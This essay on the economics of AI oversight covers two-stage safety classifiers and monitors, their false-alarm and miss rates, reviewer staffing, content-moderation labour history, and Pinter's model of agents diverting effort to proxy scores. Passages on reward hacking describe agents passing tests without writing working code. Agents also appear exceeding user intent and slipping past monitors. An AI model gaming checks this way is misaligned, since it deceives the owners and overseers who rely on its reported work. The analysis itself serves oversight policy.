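The cheap check is often a probe, the small detector that reads numbers the model has already calculated. It scores how suspicious each exchange looks. If the score is below a threshold, the exchange goes ahead without further review. If it is above, a larger classifier reads the exchange and clears most of the false alarms. The system can then block what remains, send it to a person, or both. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at that point leads to only one more automated check.

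Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from Anthropic, give a formula for the cost:

total cost = cost of the cheap check + *f* × cost of the larger classifier

Here *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the cheap check passes on. The formula leaves out harmful traffic on the assumption that there is very little of it. In the paper's illustrative figures, a probe uses 0.1% of the computing that the protected model needs, and a large separate classifier uses 25%. If the probe passes 5% of the traffic to the classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 1.4%. If it passes on 20%, the total is 5.1%.

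The cost of screening depends almost entirely on how much harmless traffic looks suspicious, rather than on how much misconduct there is. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of ways to catch misbehaving agents, a simple filter settled 74.2% of the agents' steps and passed the other 25.8% to a language model. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed on rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. This makes it hard to charge the people who misuse AI for screening, since nearly all of the cost comes from checking everyone else.

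### What the computing costs

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's 2025 weapons classifiers required 23.7% more computing and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. The 2026 version, which combines a probe with a larger classifier, would add about 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4.0. It refused 0.05% of requests during a month of real traffic to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

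The paper behind the new version, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold saving. That isn't a saving on the 23.7%. The researchers compared the new version with a single large classifier they had built in the meantime, which cost 50% more to run than the 2025 design:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
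| 2025 design | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single large classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new version uses about 1/43 as much compute as the single classifier and 1/29 as much as the 2025 design. The table is consistent with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in the table the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the drop was about a third. Before testing the older design, the researchers set its thresholds to give a low refusal rate on a collection of public chats, which probably made it less sensitive. The final design was the cheapest, but the two designs in the middle of the table had even lower refusal rates.

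The 1% also covers only screening for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fraud, cyberattacks and agents that delete the wrong files need their own detectors. If screening for each of ten subjects cost 1%, the total would be 10%, nearly all of it for the larger classifiers.

Google DeepMind found similar savings when screening for cyberattacks. It used a probe and ran the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was uncertain. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so it is safer to conclude that the two approaches were about equally accurate.

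These estimates mostly count arithmetic, but a probe also takes up time on expensive machines. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) measured this on a large Reflection AI model running on four graphics chips with 64 users at once. When the probe shared those chips, the model produced 4.8% less text, and the typical wait for the first word of an answer grew from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth chip reduced the loss of text to 0.6%, but using 25% more chips lowered output per chip by about 20%. That drop would be smaller if several copies of the model could share the extra chip.

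In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing. OpenAI and Anthropic may be taking percentages of different totals and looking for different problems, so OpenAI isn't necessarily using twenty times as much computing for the same protection. Still, a developer that budgets 1% for all of its monitoring will probably run short.

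Costs differ this much partly because some monitors read far more text than others. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of a language-model monitor as the number of tokens it reads times their price, plus the number it writes times theirs. Prices vary about tenfold across models. Over 100 steps of equal length, a monitor that rereads an agent's whole record at every step reads about 50 times as many tokens as one that reads each step once. Combined with the tenfold range in prices, this means the most expensive way to monitor the agent costs about 500 times as much as the cheapest. Storing the results of earlier reading narrows the gap. Both stages of Claude Code's automated check read the same text apart from the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first one's work.

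Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, compared a large language model with a very small one that runs on a laptop. Both looked for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by exploiting the way it is scored. They estimate that checking one task costs about $0.01 with the large model and $0.000001 with the small one. This rough estimate compares a list price with the cost of a laptop's electricity, so the real gap could easily be ten times smaller. The small model also caught more of the reward hacking, 83% of cases compared with 71%, when both models' thresholds were set to wrongly flag 5% of honest work. But it had trained on the same kind of records used in the test, which came from only three agent models, and it may do worse on others.

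### From alerts to reviewers

A false positive rate of 5% would be ruinous if people had to read every alert. Even a far lower rate needs a large staff. Suppose agents take a billion actions a day and the cheap check wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes a million alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 83,300 hours, which is a day's work for about 10,400 people on eight-hour days. The general formula is:

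reviewers = actions per day × false positive rate × share passed on × minutes per alert / 480

The 480 is the number of minutes in an eight-hour day. If a second check sends on only 1% of the alerts, 10,000 remain and 104 reviewers are enough. Alerts also arrive at weekends, so at least 40% more reviewers would be needed in either case.

The next table adds money, using the rough prices of $0.000001 for a cheap check and $0.01 for a larger model's check, and $60 for an hour of a reviewer's time. (Many content moderators cost far less.)

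| Screening of a billion actions a day | Computing per day | Alerts for people | Reviewers | Review cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap check only | $1,000 | 1 million | 10,400 | $5 million |
| Second check passes on 5% | $11,000 | 50,000 | 520 | $250,000 |
| Second check passes on 1% | $11,000 | 10,000 | 104 | $50,000 |

The second check costs $10,000 a day and saves well over $4 million in review. Running the larger model on all billion actions would cost $10 million, twice as much as having people read every alert from the cheap check. These prices are for whole tasks rather than single actions, so only the rough proportions matter. Even if computing cost several times more, human review would still make up most of the cost in every row.

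It is optimistic to assume that a second check would pass on only 1% of alerts. Anthropic tested Claude Code's two-stage check on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and 0.4% were still flagged after the second stage, so about one false alarm in twenty remained. Results are similar for automated searches for bugs in companies' software. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best methods removed 94% to 98% of false alarms, and the methods tested took between 2 and 110 seconds per alarm. On this evidence, the middle row of the table is more realistic than the last, and the billion actions need about 520 reviewers.

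*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a two-day test of computer security monitoring in which software, a language model and human analysts screened events in turn. Each day, 422,509 events set off 4,732 signals, which the software combined into 85 alerts for the language model. The model kept 22 or 26, depending on which of two models the researchers used. Another 21 rare and severe signals went straight to the analysts, who ended up with 42 to 47 alerts a day, including two or three false ones. The language model cost at most $0.76 a day. If each alert took an analyst five minutes at $60 an hour, the analysts' time would cost more than $200 a day. Most of the reduction came before the alerts reached the language model, so a developer short of reviewers might gain more from combining related signals than from buying a better model.

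Real systems can produce very few alerts for the number of records they screen. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of records of its own staff's coding agents over five months and sent about 1,000 moderately serious cases to reviewers. That is at most about one record in 20,000. At that rate, a billion records a day would produce up to 50,000 alerts. The rate for public use could be lower, because many of the 1,000 cases came from deliberate tests, or higher, because the public probably uses agents in stranger ways than OpenAI's engineers do. A low alert rate can also mean that a monitor misses a lot. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice.

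### Missed cases and wrongly stopped work

A second check that filters out false alarms also filters out some real cases. Anthropic tested Claude Code's check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

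Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how serious the harm is. Suppose 1,000 of the billion daily actions are harmful and the cheap check flags 930 of them, along with a million harmless ones. Without a second check, reviewers would open more than 1,000 alerts for each real case. If the second check keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers see 837 real cases among about 10,800 alerts, or one in 13. The second check loses 93 real cases and saves $4.95 million. Having people review all of the first check's alerts to find those 93 would cost about $53,000 per case, even if the reviewers never made a mistake. That would be worth spending to catch an attempt to build a biological weapon, but not an unwanted advert.

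Whoever sets the thresholds has to trade false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never flag ordinary users. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 1.2% of long ones. It missed 9% of attacks in one set of tests and 26% in another. A public body that cared more about attacks might choose a lower threshold and accept more interruptions.

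Screening also costs users money when it blocks harmless requests. A screen that refused 0.05% of a billion harmless requests a day would block 500,000 of them. If each refusal wasted two minutes of someone's time, valued at $60 an hour, users would lose $1 million a day, 20 times the cost of the 104 reviewers. At the 2025 rate of 0.38%, they would lose $7.6 million a day. A developer that blocks suspicious requests automatically, instead of paying people to review them first, saves money on payroll but wastes its users' time.

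A wrong block does less harm when the agent can try again. When Claude Code's check wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually needs only one retry to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program asks the user. But false alarms add up over a long job. If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, a job with 100 such actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block.

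The interruptions also affect some people more than others. In the tests on Reflection AI's model, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but 5.44% of the harmless records that the researchers had chosen as a harder test. People who defend computer systems for a living write requests that look much like an attacker's, so they probably see far more false alarms than other programmers.

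### Which costs have fallen

The cost per token has fallen furthest. The drop from 23.7% to about 1% is roughly a 24-fold saving, about enough to offset two years of fivefold growth in traffic (5 × 5 = 25). But a developer can make this saving only once, and a third year of such growth would raise the screening bill above its original level if computing prices stayed the same. A probe's cost tends to fall when the model becomes cheaper to run, so it can keep pace with falling token prices better than a separate screening model can.

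There is little sign that the fixed costs of building and testing a screen have fallen. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million passages, each labelled by a language model working through a series of questions. Accuracy was still improving at a million, which is a reason to spend more. Google DeepMind found that training one type of probe on very long texts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, and avoided most of that expense with a better design. Anthropic's testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break its 2026 system. Much of this work must be repeated for every new model, because a probe is trained on the internal numbers of one particular model.

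The cost of reviewing each alert has hardly changed, because a person still needs several minutes to read the case and decide. Better screening reduces the number of alerts but not the time each one takes, and those that remain after two automated checks are likely to be the difficult ones. As computing gets cheaper, reviewers' time will make up more of the total cost.

### When the number of reviewers is fixed

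If traffic rises tenfold and the screen stays the same, the developer needs 1,040 reviewers instead of 104. To manage with 104, it has to cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, or add a second check that passes only a tenth of the alerts on to reviewers. With traffic growing fivefold a year, the false positive rate would have to fall by 80% every year to keep the number of reviewers constant.

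Anthropic's figures leave it unclear whether the rate of false alarms can fall fast enough to offset growing use. A drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% in about a year would have more than offset a fivefold increase in use, but a drop from 0.073% to 0.05% would have offset far less than that. Only a better detector can reduce false alarms without missing more real cases.

A developer that can't hire enough reviewers or improve its screen fast enough has to choose which alerts to open. In proposals for monitoring AI agents that might work against their operators, reviewers have a fixed amount of time and use it on the most suspicious actions. The same approach suits ordinary misuse. The 104 reviewers can open about 10,000 alerts a day, so if 100,000 arrive, they open the most suspicious tenth. Suppose that tenth contains 60% of the real cases. The reviewers would find six times as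 many as they would by opening alerts at random, but they would miss the other 40%. By checking a small random sample of the unopened alerts, the developer could estimate how many real cases it was missing and what it would gain by hiring more reviewers.

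## What content moderation shows about who bears the cost

Social media companies had more material than people could check long before AI developers did. They pay for content moderation (deciding which posts stay online), and the largest platforms also pay the EU's supervision fee. But part of the burden has fallen on low-paid contract workers, users, and people in countries where the companies had few moderators who knew the language.

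### Facebook's growing workforce

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a study for New York University's Stern business school, describes how Facebook's moderation grew. Around 2009, a team of twelve employees followed a single page of rules. By 2010 they could no longer keep up, and the company turned to outside contractors, which were cheaper and could hire quickly.

| | Users | Moderators | Users per moderator |
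| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 2009 | 100 million | 12 | 8.3 million |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2016 | 1.7 billion | 4,500 | 378,000 |
| 2020 | 2.5 billion | 15,000 | 167,000 |

US law did little to force this spending. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Facebook hired moderators because users and advertisers would otherwise have left, and some of its largest changes followed scandals. In 2013 it removed jokes about rape after big companies threatened to withdraw advertising. In 2017 a man in Thailand streamed himself killing his baby daughter, and the video stayed up for about 24 hours. Soon afterwards, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced 3,000 more moderators.

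By 2020, users and software were flagging more than three million items a day on Facebook. Zuckerberg had admitted in November 2018 that moderators got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong. From these figures, Barrett infers that moderators made about 300,000 mistakes a day. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people reviewed every flagged item and that the error rate hadn't changed since 2018.

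The workload fits what moderators described. For *The Trauma Floor*, an investigation for The Verge, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. One of them made about 1,500 decisions a week. At that pace, reviewing three million items a day would require 14,000 people, close to the 15,000 that Facebook had.

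He spent less than 30 seconds on each item. If people reviewed each AI alert in 30 seconds instead of five minutes, a billion agent actions a day would require 52 reviewers instead of 520. But Facebook's error rate suggests that reviewing this quickly can lead to wrong decisions, and an alert about an agent may involve a much longer record than a post.

Facebook measured quality by having others recheck 50 or 60 of each moderator's weekly decisions. The target was 95% agreement, and the Phoenix site was at about 92%. Samples of this size are too small to score one person reliably, though they work well when pooled across a site with a thousand moderators. A moderator who is right 92% of the time could easily score 85% one week and 99% the next, and Cognizant could dismiss people over a handful of errors. The score also measured only whether two people agreed. One moderator pointed out that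 if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct.

### The savings from outsourcing

A Phoenix moderator earned $28,800 a year, while Newton put the median Facebook employee's pay at $240,000, including bonuses and shares. The comparison exaggerates what Facebook saved by outsourcing, because many of its employees were engineers and it would have paid moderators less than the median even if it had employed them directly. Still, the gap shows how differently the company valued the two kinds of work.

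Moderators' wages were probably a small part of the cost of moderation. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, cite Zuckerberg's 2019 statement that the company would spend $3.7 billion, or 5% of its revenue, on moderation. If all 15,000 moderators had earned the Phoenix wage, their pay would have totaled $432 million, about 12% of that. The rest would have had to cover other expenses, such as software, offices and contractors' margins.

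Barrett recommended doubling the number of moderators and making them employees. Paying another 15,000 moderators at Phoenix wages would have cost $432 million a year, or about six days of Facebook's profit at its late-2018 rate. Employing them directly would have cost more. Facebook could clearly afford this, so its decision not to do it was based on what it expected to gain.

Facebook also got a great deal of free checking by relying on users to report offensive posts, which Barrett describes as another form of outsourcing. In 2017 Zuckerberg wrote that the company reviewed content once someone had reported it, and that earlier reports might have prevented some suicides. Barrett objects that this shifts responsibility for a system Facebook designed onto its users.

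### Injuries that the bill left out

Phoenix moderators told Newton about panic attacks during training and symptoms of trauma that continued after they left. Cognizant provided a counsellor for part of the day and nine minutes of daily "wellness time", but its support ended when the job did. After that, workers, their insurers or public health services paid for any treatment.

Higher pay can compensate moderators for the risk only if they know what they are agreeing to when they apply. The Phoenix job paid $15 an hour, $4 above Arizona's minimum wage, a difference of about $7,700 a year. Cognizant said its recruiters showed applicants examples of the material. In Kenya, however, a former moderator told a court that nobody had warned him what he would see. He said that on his first day he watched a video of militants killing five men, and that he stayed because he didn't want to lose the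 job.

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators who had worked for its contractors in four US states. The settlement covered about 11,250 people and gave each at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis such as post-traumatic stress disorder. The average was about $4,600 per person before lawyers' fees. The $52 million was 1.4% of the $3.7 billion. Moderators outside the United States received none of it.

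Lawsuits in Kenya have become the main test of whether a platform must pay for injuries to a contractor's staff abroad. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta, which owns Facebook, and its contractor Sama in May 2022. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it in Nairobi, and more than 180 other moderators sued two months later. They alleged unfair dismissal and said Meta had told its next contractor not to hire them.

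Meta argued that it had no business in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* recounts how a labour judge instead found that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they worked on Facebook's software. This resembles Calabresi's reasoning, since whoever controls the software can blur images or mute the sound more cheaply than each contractor can. In June 2023, the court also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care. Mediation failed later that year, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue.

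Neither case had reached a final judgment more than two years later. Meta and Sama went to the Supreme Court, but the labour court refused to wait for it (The Eastleigh Voice, *Court allows Facebook moderators' case against Meta to proceed*). The labour court then postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026 (Capital FM, 2026). On 22 April it ordered a Meta director and others to be cross-examined on their written statements (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The dispute was still open in mid-November, when a human rights group was calling for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

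The companies deny the claims and say professionals looked after moderators' mental health. Whatever the court decides, a company with thousands of lawyers can wait four years for a ruling far more easily than an unemployed moderator who needs treatment.

A country that competes for jobs on price will find it hard to make the employer pay for injuries, because the work can move. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal problem to Kenya's president. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect sided with Meta. The moderators' court papers put their pay at about $2.20 an hour, compared with $18 to $20 for similar work elsewhere.

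AI companies already use the same workforce. In August 2026, Muthoni reported a new suit for about $28 million against Meta and Sama (*30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). Some of the workers had labelled recordings from Meta's smart glasses to train its AI, and one said the first material he received was entirely sexual. By then, Sama had stopped moderating posts for Meta. When Meta also ended a major contract at Sama's Nairobi office, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, according to the US broadcaster WHIO. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes a worker who had spent eight years labelling data, mainly for outsourcing firms that serve companies such as Meta and Google. These firms could easily hire people to review AI alerts next.

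### Smaller languages

Moderators can't judge a threat in a language they don't understand, so each language needs its own staff. Covering one language around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. If each costs $60,000 a year, the total is $300,000 a year. That is 0.3 cents per user for a language with 100 million users, but 30 cents per user for a language with one million, which may be more than the platform earns from each of them in a poor country.

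The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, which makes the gaps visible. In its first report, in late 2023, the platform X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, two for Italian and one for Polish. X had recently cut its staff heavily, so other platforms probably did better, and some of the English speakers were covering the rest of the world. No similar rule requires platforms to report how many moderators work in Amharic or Tigrinya, two of Ethiopia's main languages.

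In 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Ethiopia, of links to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post, gunmen killed him outside his home. His son and others sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022, alleging that its algorithms had amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. They want Meta to hire enough moderators who speak the necessary languages and have local knowledge, and to set up a $1.6 billion fund for victims. Kenya's High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. Gathimba reports that the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for Meta's arguments against new evidence.

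More moderators might not have been enough, because paying for reviewers achieves little if the company overrules them or ignores what they find. Gathimba writes that Facebook preferred milder steps to removing posts because removals could hurt its user engagement metrics. Local organisations that Meta had recruited to report dangerous posts also complained that the company was slow to act on their reports.

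### How strict a platform wants to be

A platform that seeks profit will hire moderators until another one would cost more than the revenue they bring in. Liu and colleagues show that how strict a platform makes its rules depends on how it makes money. In their model, users differ in how extreme their posts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each user benefits from being on the platform but dislikes posts more extreme than their own, and the dislike grows with how extreme the post is. If the platform removes the most extreme users, it loses them but can attract milder ones.

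A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose that being on the platform is worth 0.32 to each person, that people get no pleasure from posting, and that moderation is free and perfect. Without moderation, the platform is so unpleasant that only people above 0.6 on the scale join, 40% of the population. If it removes everyone above 0.8, the mildest person loses exactly 0.32 from reading what is left, so everyone below 0.8 is willing to join:

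| Goal | Removes everyone above | Share of people on the platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most users, to show them advertising | 0.80 | 80% |
| Greatest total benefit to users | 0.57 | 57% |
| Most revenue from subscriptions | 0.46 | 46% |

Someone at 0.7 gains 0.32 from being on the platform but makes the milder 70% of people worse off by a combined 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7), so users as a whole would be better off without them. The advertising platform keeps them because the milder users, though unhappy, still stay and see the adverts. A subscription platform can't charge people who are only just willing to stay for free, so it removes more people, which makes the site pleasant enough for the remaining users to pay a fee of about 0.21.

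In the full model, the order is the same when platforms moderate, with advertising platforms less strict than would be best for society and subscription platforms stricter. Advertising platforms may also have little reason to improve their moderation software, since better software can reduce their number of users, while subscription platforms always benefit from improving it. Liu and colleagues conclude that any regulation should treat the two kinds of platform differently. Their result also gives some reason to doubt social media executives' promises to fix moderation with better technology.

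The model is theoretical and doesn't test these predictions on real platforms. It also counts only the benefits and harms to potential users. If a post leads to the murder of someone who has never used the platform, the platform may lose no revenue, whether it sells adverts or subscriptions. Advertisers can partly correct this when a scandal embarrasses them, as in 2013, but they are less likely to notice a threat written in Tigrinya.

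### Replacing moderators with AI

In March 2020, early in the pandemic, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent most moderators home and relied more on automated systems. Barrett describes how Facebook's system, meant to catch people profiting from the virus, mistakenly flagged volunteers who were making masks for doctors and nurses. YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice its usual number. It reinstated about half of the videos whose owners appealed, compared with about a quarter in normal times. Automation reduced the need for reviewers, but users lost videos and had to spend time getting them back.

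Those systems predate today's language models, which understand context much better. In 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut hundreds of moderation and safety jobs in Britain, relying more on AI and moving some of the work to other offices and contractors. About 150 of its staff in Berlin had gone on strike over similar plans. TikTok said automation accounted for more than 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. That figure is the software's share of removals and doesn't measure how well the software works. A system that missed half of all threats could still reach that share if human moderators found few of the ones it missed.

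In January 2025 Meta changed its content rules, dropped its US fact-checkers, and said its software would look mainly for serious violations such as terrorism and fraud, and wait for users to report most others. Over the following months, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, while bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. These figures can't show whether AI makes better decisions than people, because they are Meta's own measurements and reflect a decision to remove less.

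In March 2026 Meta said it would use more advanced AI for tasks such as repeated reviews of graphic content, and would rely less on outside contractors. It reported that in early tests the new systems found twice as much sexual solicitation by adults as its review teams did, with a much lower error rate. If these results hold up, moderation would improve and people would be spared some of the most harmful work. But Meta chose which tests to publish, and solicitation is probably easier to recognise than a veiled threat in a language with little training data.

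Workers bear much of the cost of the transition. Telus, a Canadian company that moderated for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its contract ended. In September 2026, a small union asked a court to cancel the layoffs, calling them retaliation (*Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, The Straits Times, 2026). More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. The end of the contract doesn't prove that AI took over the work, since Meta could have given it to another contractor. But in both Barcelona and Nairobi, Meta could end the work by ending a contract, and the contractor dismissed the staff.

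### From posts to agent actions

AI developers can probably repeat many of these savings. They can send alerts to contractors in poor countries, allow 30 seconds per alert, and leave the contractors' staff to deal with the effects of reading about abuse and suicide. A law that charges developers for oversight would therefore also have to cover reviewers' working conditions, or developers could comply while shifting much of the burden to reviewers.

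However, an AI developer can't count on users to report problems for free, as platforms do. Any reader of a public post can report it. Someone who asks a chatbot to write scam messages won't report the conversation, and the people who receive the messages may not know that AI wrote them. When an agent changes a company's records overnight, perhaps nobody sees it. The developer or deployer therefore has to pay for detection that Facebook got partly from volunteers.

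Reviewing private material also costs more. In Phoenix, moderators had to leave their phones in lockers and couldn't bring in pens, paper or even a gum wrapper, in case they wrote down a Facebook user's details. There is more reason for such precautions with private chats, and sending the chats to a contractor abroad adds another place where they can leak.

Moderators can also often act before a post has done all its harm. Facebook took down the video from Thailand after about 370,000 views, which was far too late for many viewers but kept others from seeing it. In Amare's case, someone could have removed the posts at any time over three weeks. An agent's irreversible actions have to be checked before they happen, so people must be available whenever the agent is about to take one. That costs more than having people work through a queue, where posts from a busy night can wait until morning.

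The commercial incentives also differ. In Liu and colleagues' model, platforms moderate because people dislike what others post. AI users don't see each other's conversations, so one customer's fraud doesn't make the service less pleasant for others, and customers will pay mainly to prevent errors that hurt them.

A developer can retrain a faulty model, so money spent on review today can reduce the number of alerts next year. Platforms lack this advantage because someone whose hateful post is deleted may post again the next day. But the reviewers' findings have to reach the people who train the model. The Phoenix moderators worked for a separate company, and its confidentiality agreements barred them from even acknowledging that Facebook was the client. A developer that outsources review in the same way will save on wages but may learn much less from the reviewers' work.

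## Whether companies would buy enough oversight on their own

A company whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier loses money, so it already has a reason to check the agent's work. If such losses were enough to get companies to buy the right amount of oversight, no law would have to make anyone pay for it.

Companies may buy too little oversight when many of them share the harm. Suppose the AI agents of 1,000 companies could together bring down a payment network, which would cost each company $10 million. Extra checks at one company cost $20,000 a year, save it $5,000 in ordinary errors and cut the yearly chance of a collapse by one in 100,000. That cut is worth $100 to the company and $100,000 to all 1,000 together. The company won't buy the checks, because it would pay $20,000 for a benefit of $5,100. But if all 1,000 companies bought them, the chance of a collapse would fall by one percentage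 point, and each would gain $105,000 for its $20,000.

### Agents that work for a score

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) includes this problem in a model of a whole economy. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives Pinter's own views.

In the model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent splits its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns a "proxy score". A coding agent might, for example, pass its tests without writing the software the owner wanted. The owner knows what the agent's objective is but can't dictate how it uses the capacity. The agent picks the split that maximises

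expected share of income kept × profit from useful work + proxy score

Owners don't expect to keep all their income, because a loss may hit every firm at once. The chance of that loss is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total capacity that agents divert across the economy and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. One firm is too small to change X noticeably, so its owner treats the risk as fixed.

Price changes limit how much capacity the agents divert, to some extent. When agents divert more, firms need fewer workers to go with the remaining useful work, so wages fall. Lower wages make useful work more profitable at the margin, which gives it more weight in the agents' objective. The common loss has the opposite effect. It cuts profits but not the proxy score, so a higher risk of loss gives useful work less weight, and agents divert more.

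The same economy can therefore end up in very different states. In one example, agents divert either about 3% or about 87% of capacity, with the same technology and rewards. The chance of a common loss is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. Pinter assumed here that the loss would destroy 99% of output, so the example shows what can happen in the model and is not a forecast.

Owners in the basic model also install too much AI. Each owner ignores the risk its agents add for everyone else, and also ignores that when all firms expand, wages rise, which encourages diversion. In a numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people.

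### More checks or less computing

Pinter found that owners don't always buy too few checks. In this version of the model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to score well with useless code. If all firms verify more, useful production grows, firms compete for workers and wages rise. Each owner worked out the benefit at the old wage, so the checks turn out to be worth less than expected. Without the common loss, people would be slightly better off if all firms verified a little less. But more verification also makes that loss less likely, so when it is included, owners could be buying either too much verification or too little.

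The answer is clearer if firms pay for the extra verification by buying less computing. Suppose agents have 100 units of capacity and divert 10, leaving 90 for useful work. If firms instead buy 98 units and spend the savings on checks that cut diversion to 8, they still get 90 units of useful work, and the common loss becomes less likely. Pinter showed that when all firms make a small shift of this kind together, welfare rises even where adding verification without reducing capacity would not raise it.

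This supports a duty to verify, though a narrower one than supporters of oversight might hope for. The case for it is strongest if companies respond by running somewhat fewer agents and checking them better. Nothing in the model suggests that a single firm would make this change alone, since most of the reduction in risk would go to others.

### Charging for AI capacity

A charge on computing capacity, meant to discourage excessive investment, can backfire when the economy has more than one sector. For example, one sector might make software and the other devices, with buyers wanting both together. In Pinter's numerical example, agents in the first sector divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the second divert only 0.25%.

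A charge on software capacity shrinks the sector where most of the diversion happens, which leaves people better off. A charge on device capacity leaves them worse off, even though it reduces the amount of AI in the device sector. With fewer devices, software is less scarce and its price falls, so useful software work pays less and the software agents divert more.

| Small charge on | Change in total diversion | Change in welfare |
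| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

(The figures are rates of change per unit of charge, in the model's own units.)

The uniform charge did well in this example and raised welfare in all 27 variants that Pinter tried. This matters because a government is unlikely to know which sector's agents divert more. But the gain was small. A uniform charge of about 10% of the cost of installing more capacity was worth as much to people as a 0.047% rise in their consumption, or $23.50 a year to someone who spends $50,000. In the model, all the money goes back to households, so the result leaves out any benefit from spending it on inspectors.

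How much these effects matter depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. The models' central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. At those values, the risk of a common loss hardly changes what the agents do. But Pinter points out that the low diversion came largely from the models' answers, so the calculation can't confirm it. Two of the 36 scenarios the models proposed had loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

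### Cheap automation and expensive checking

In Pinter's model, owners can always buy more verification at a price. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the worry that there won't be enough people to do it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

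cost to verify = wage × time until errors show / experience of the checker

The cost of doing a task with AI falls steadily as computing power grows, but the cost of checking the result depends on people. A compiler, the program that translates code for a computer, reveals some mistakes within milliseconds. It may take years to find out that an investment was bad, and someone has to be responsible for it in the meantime.

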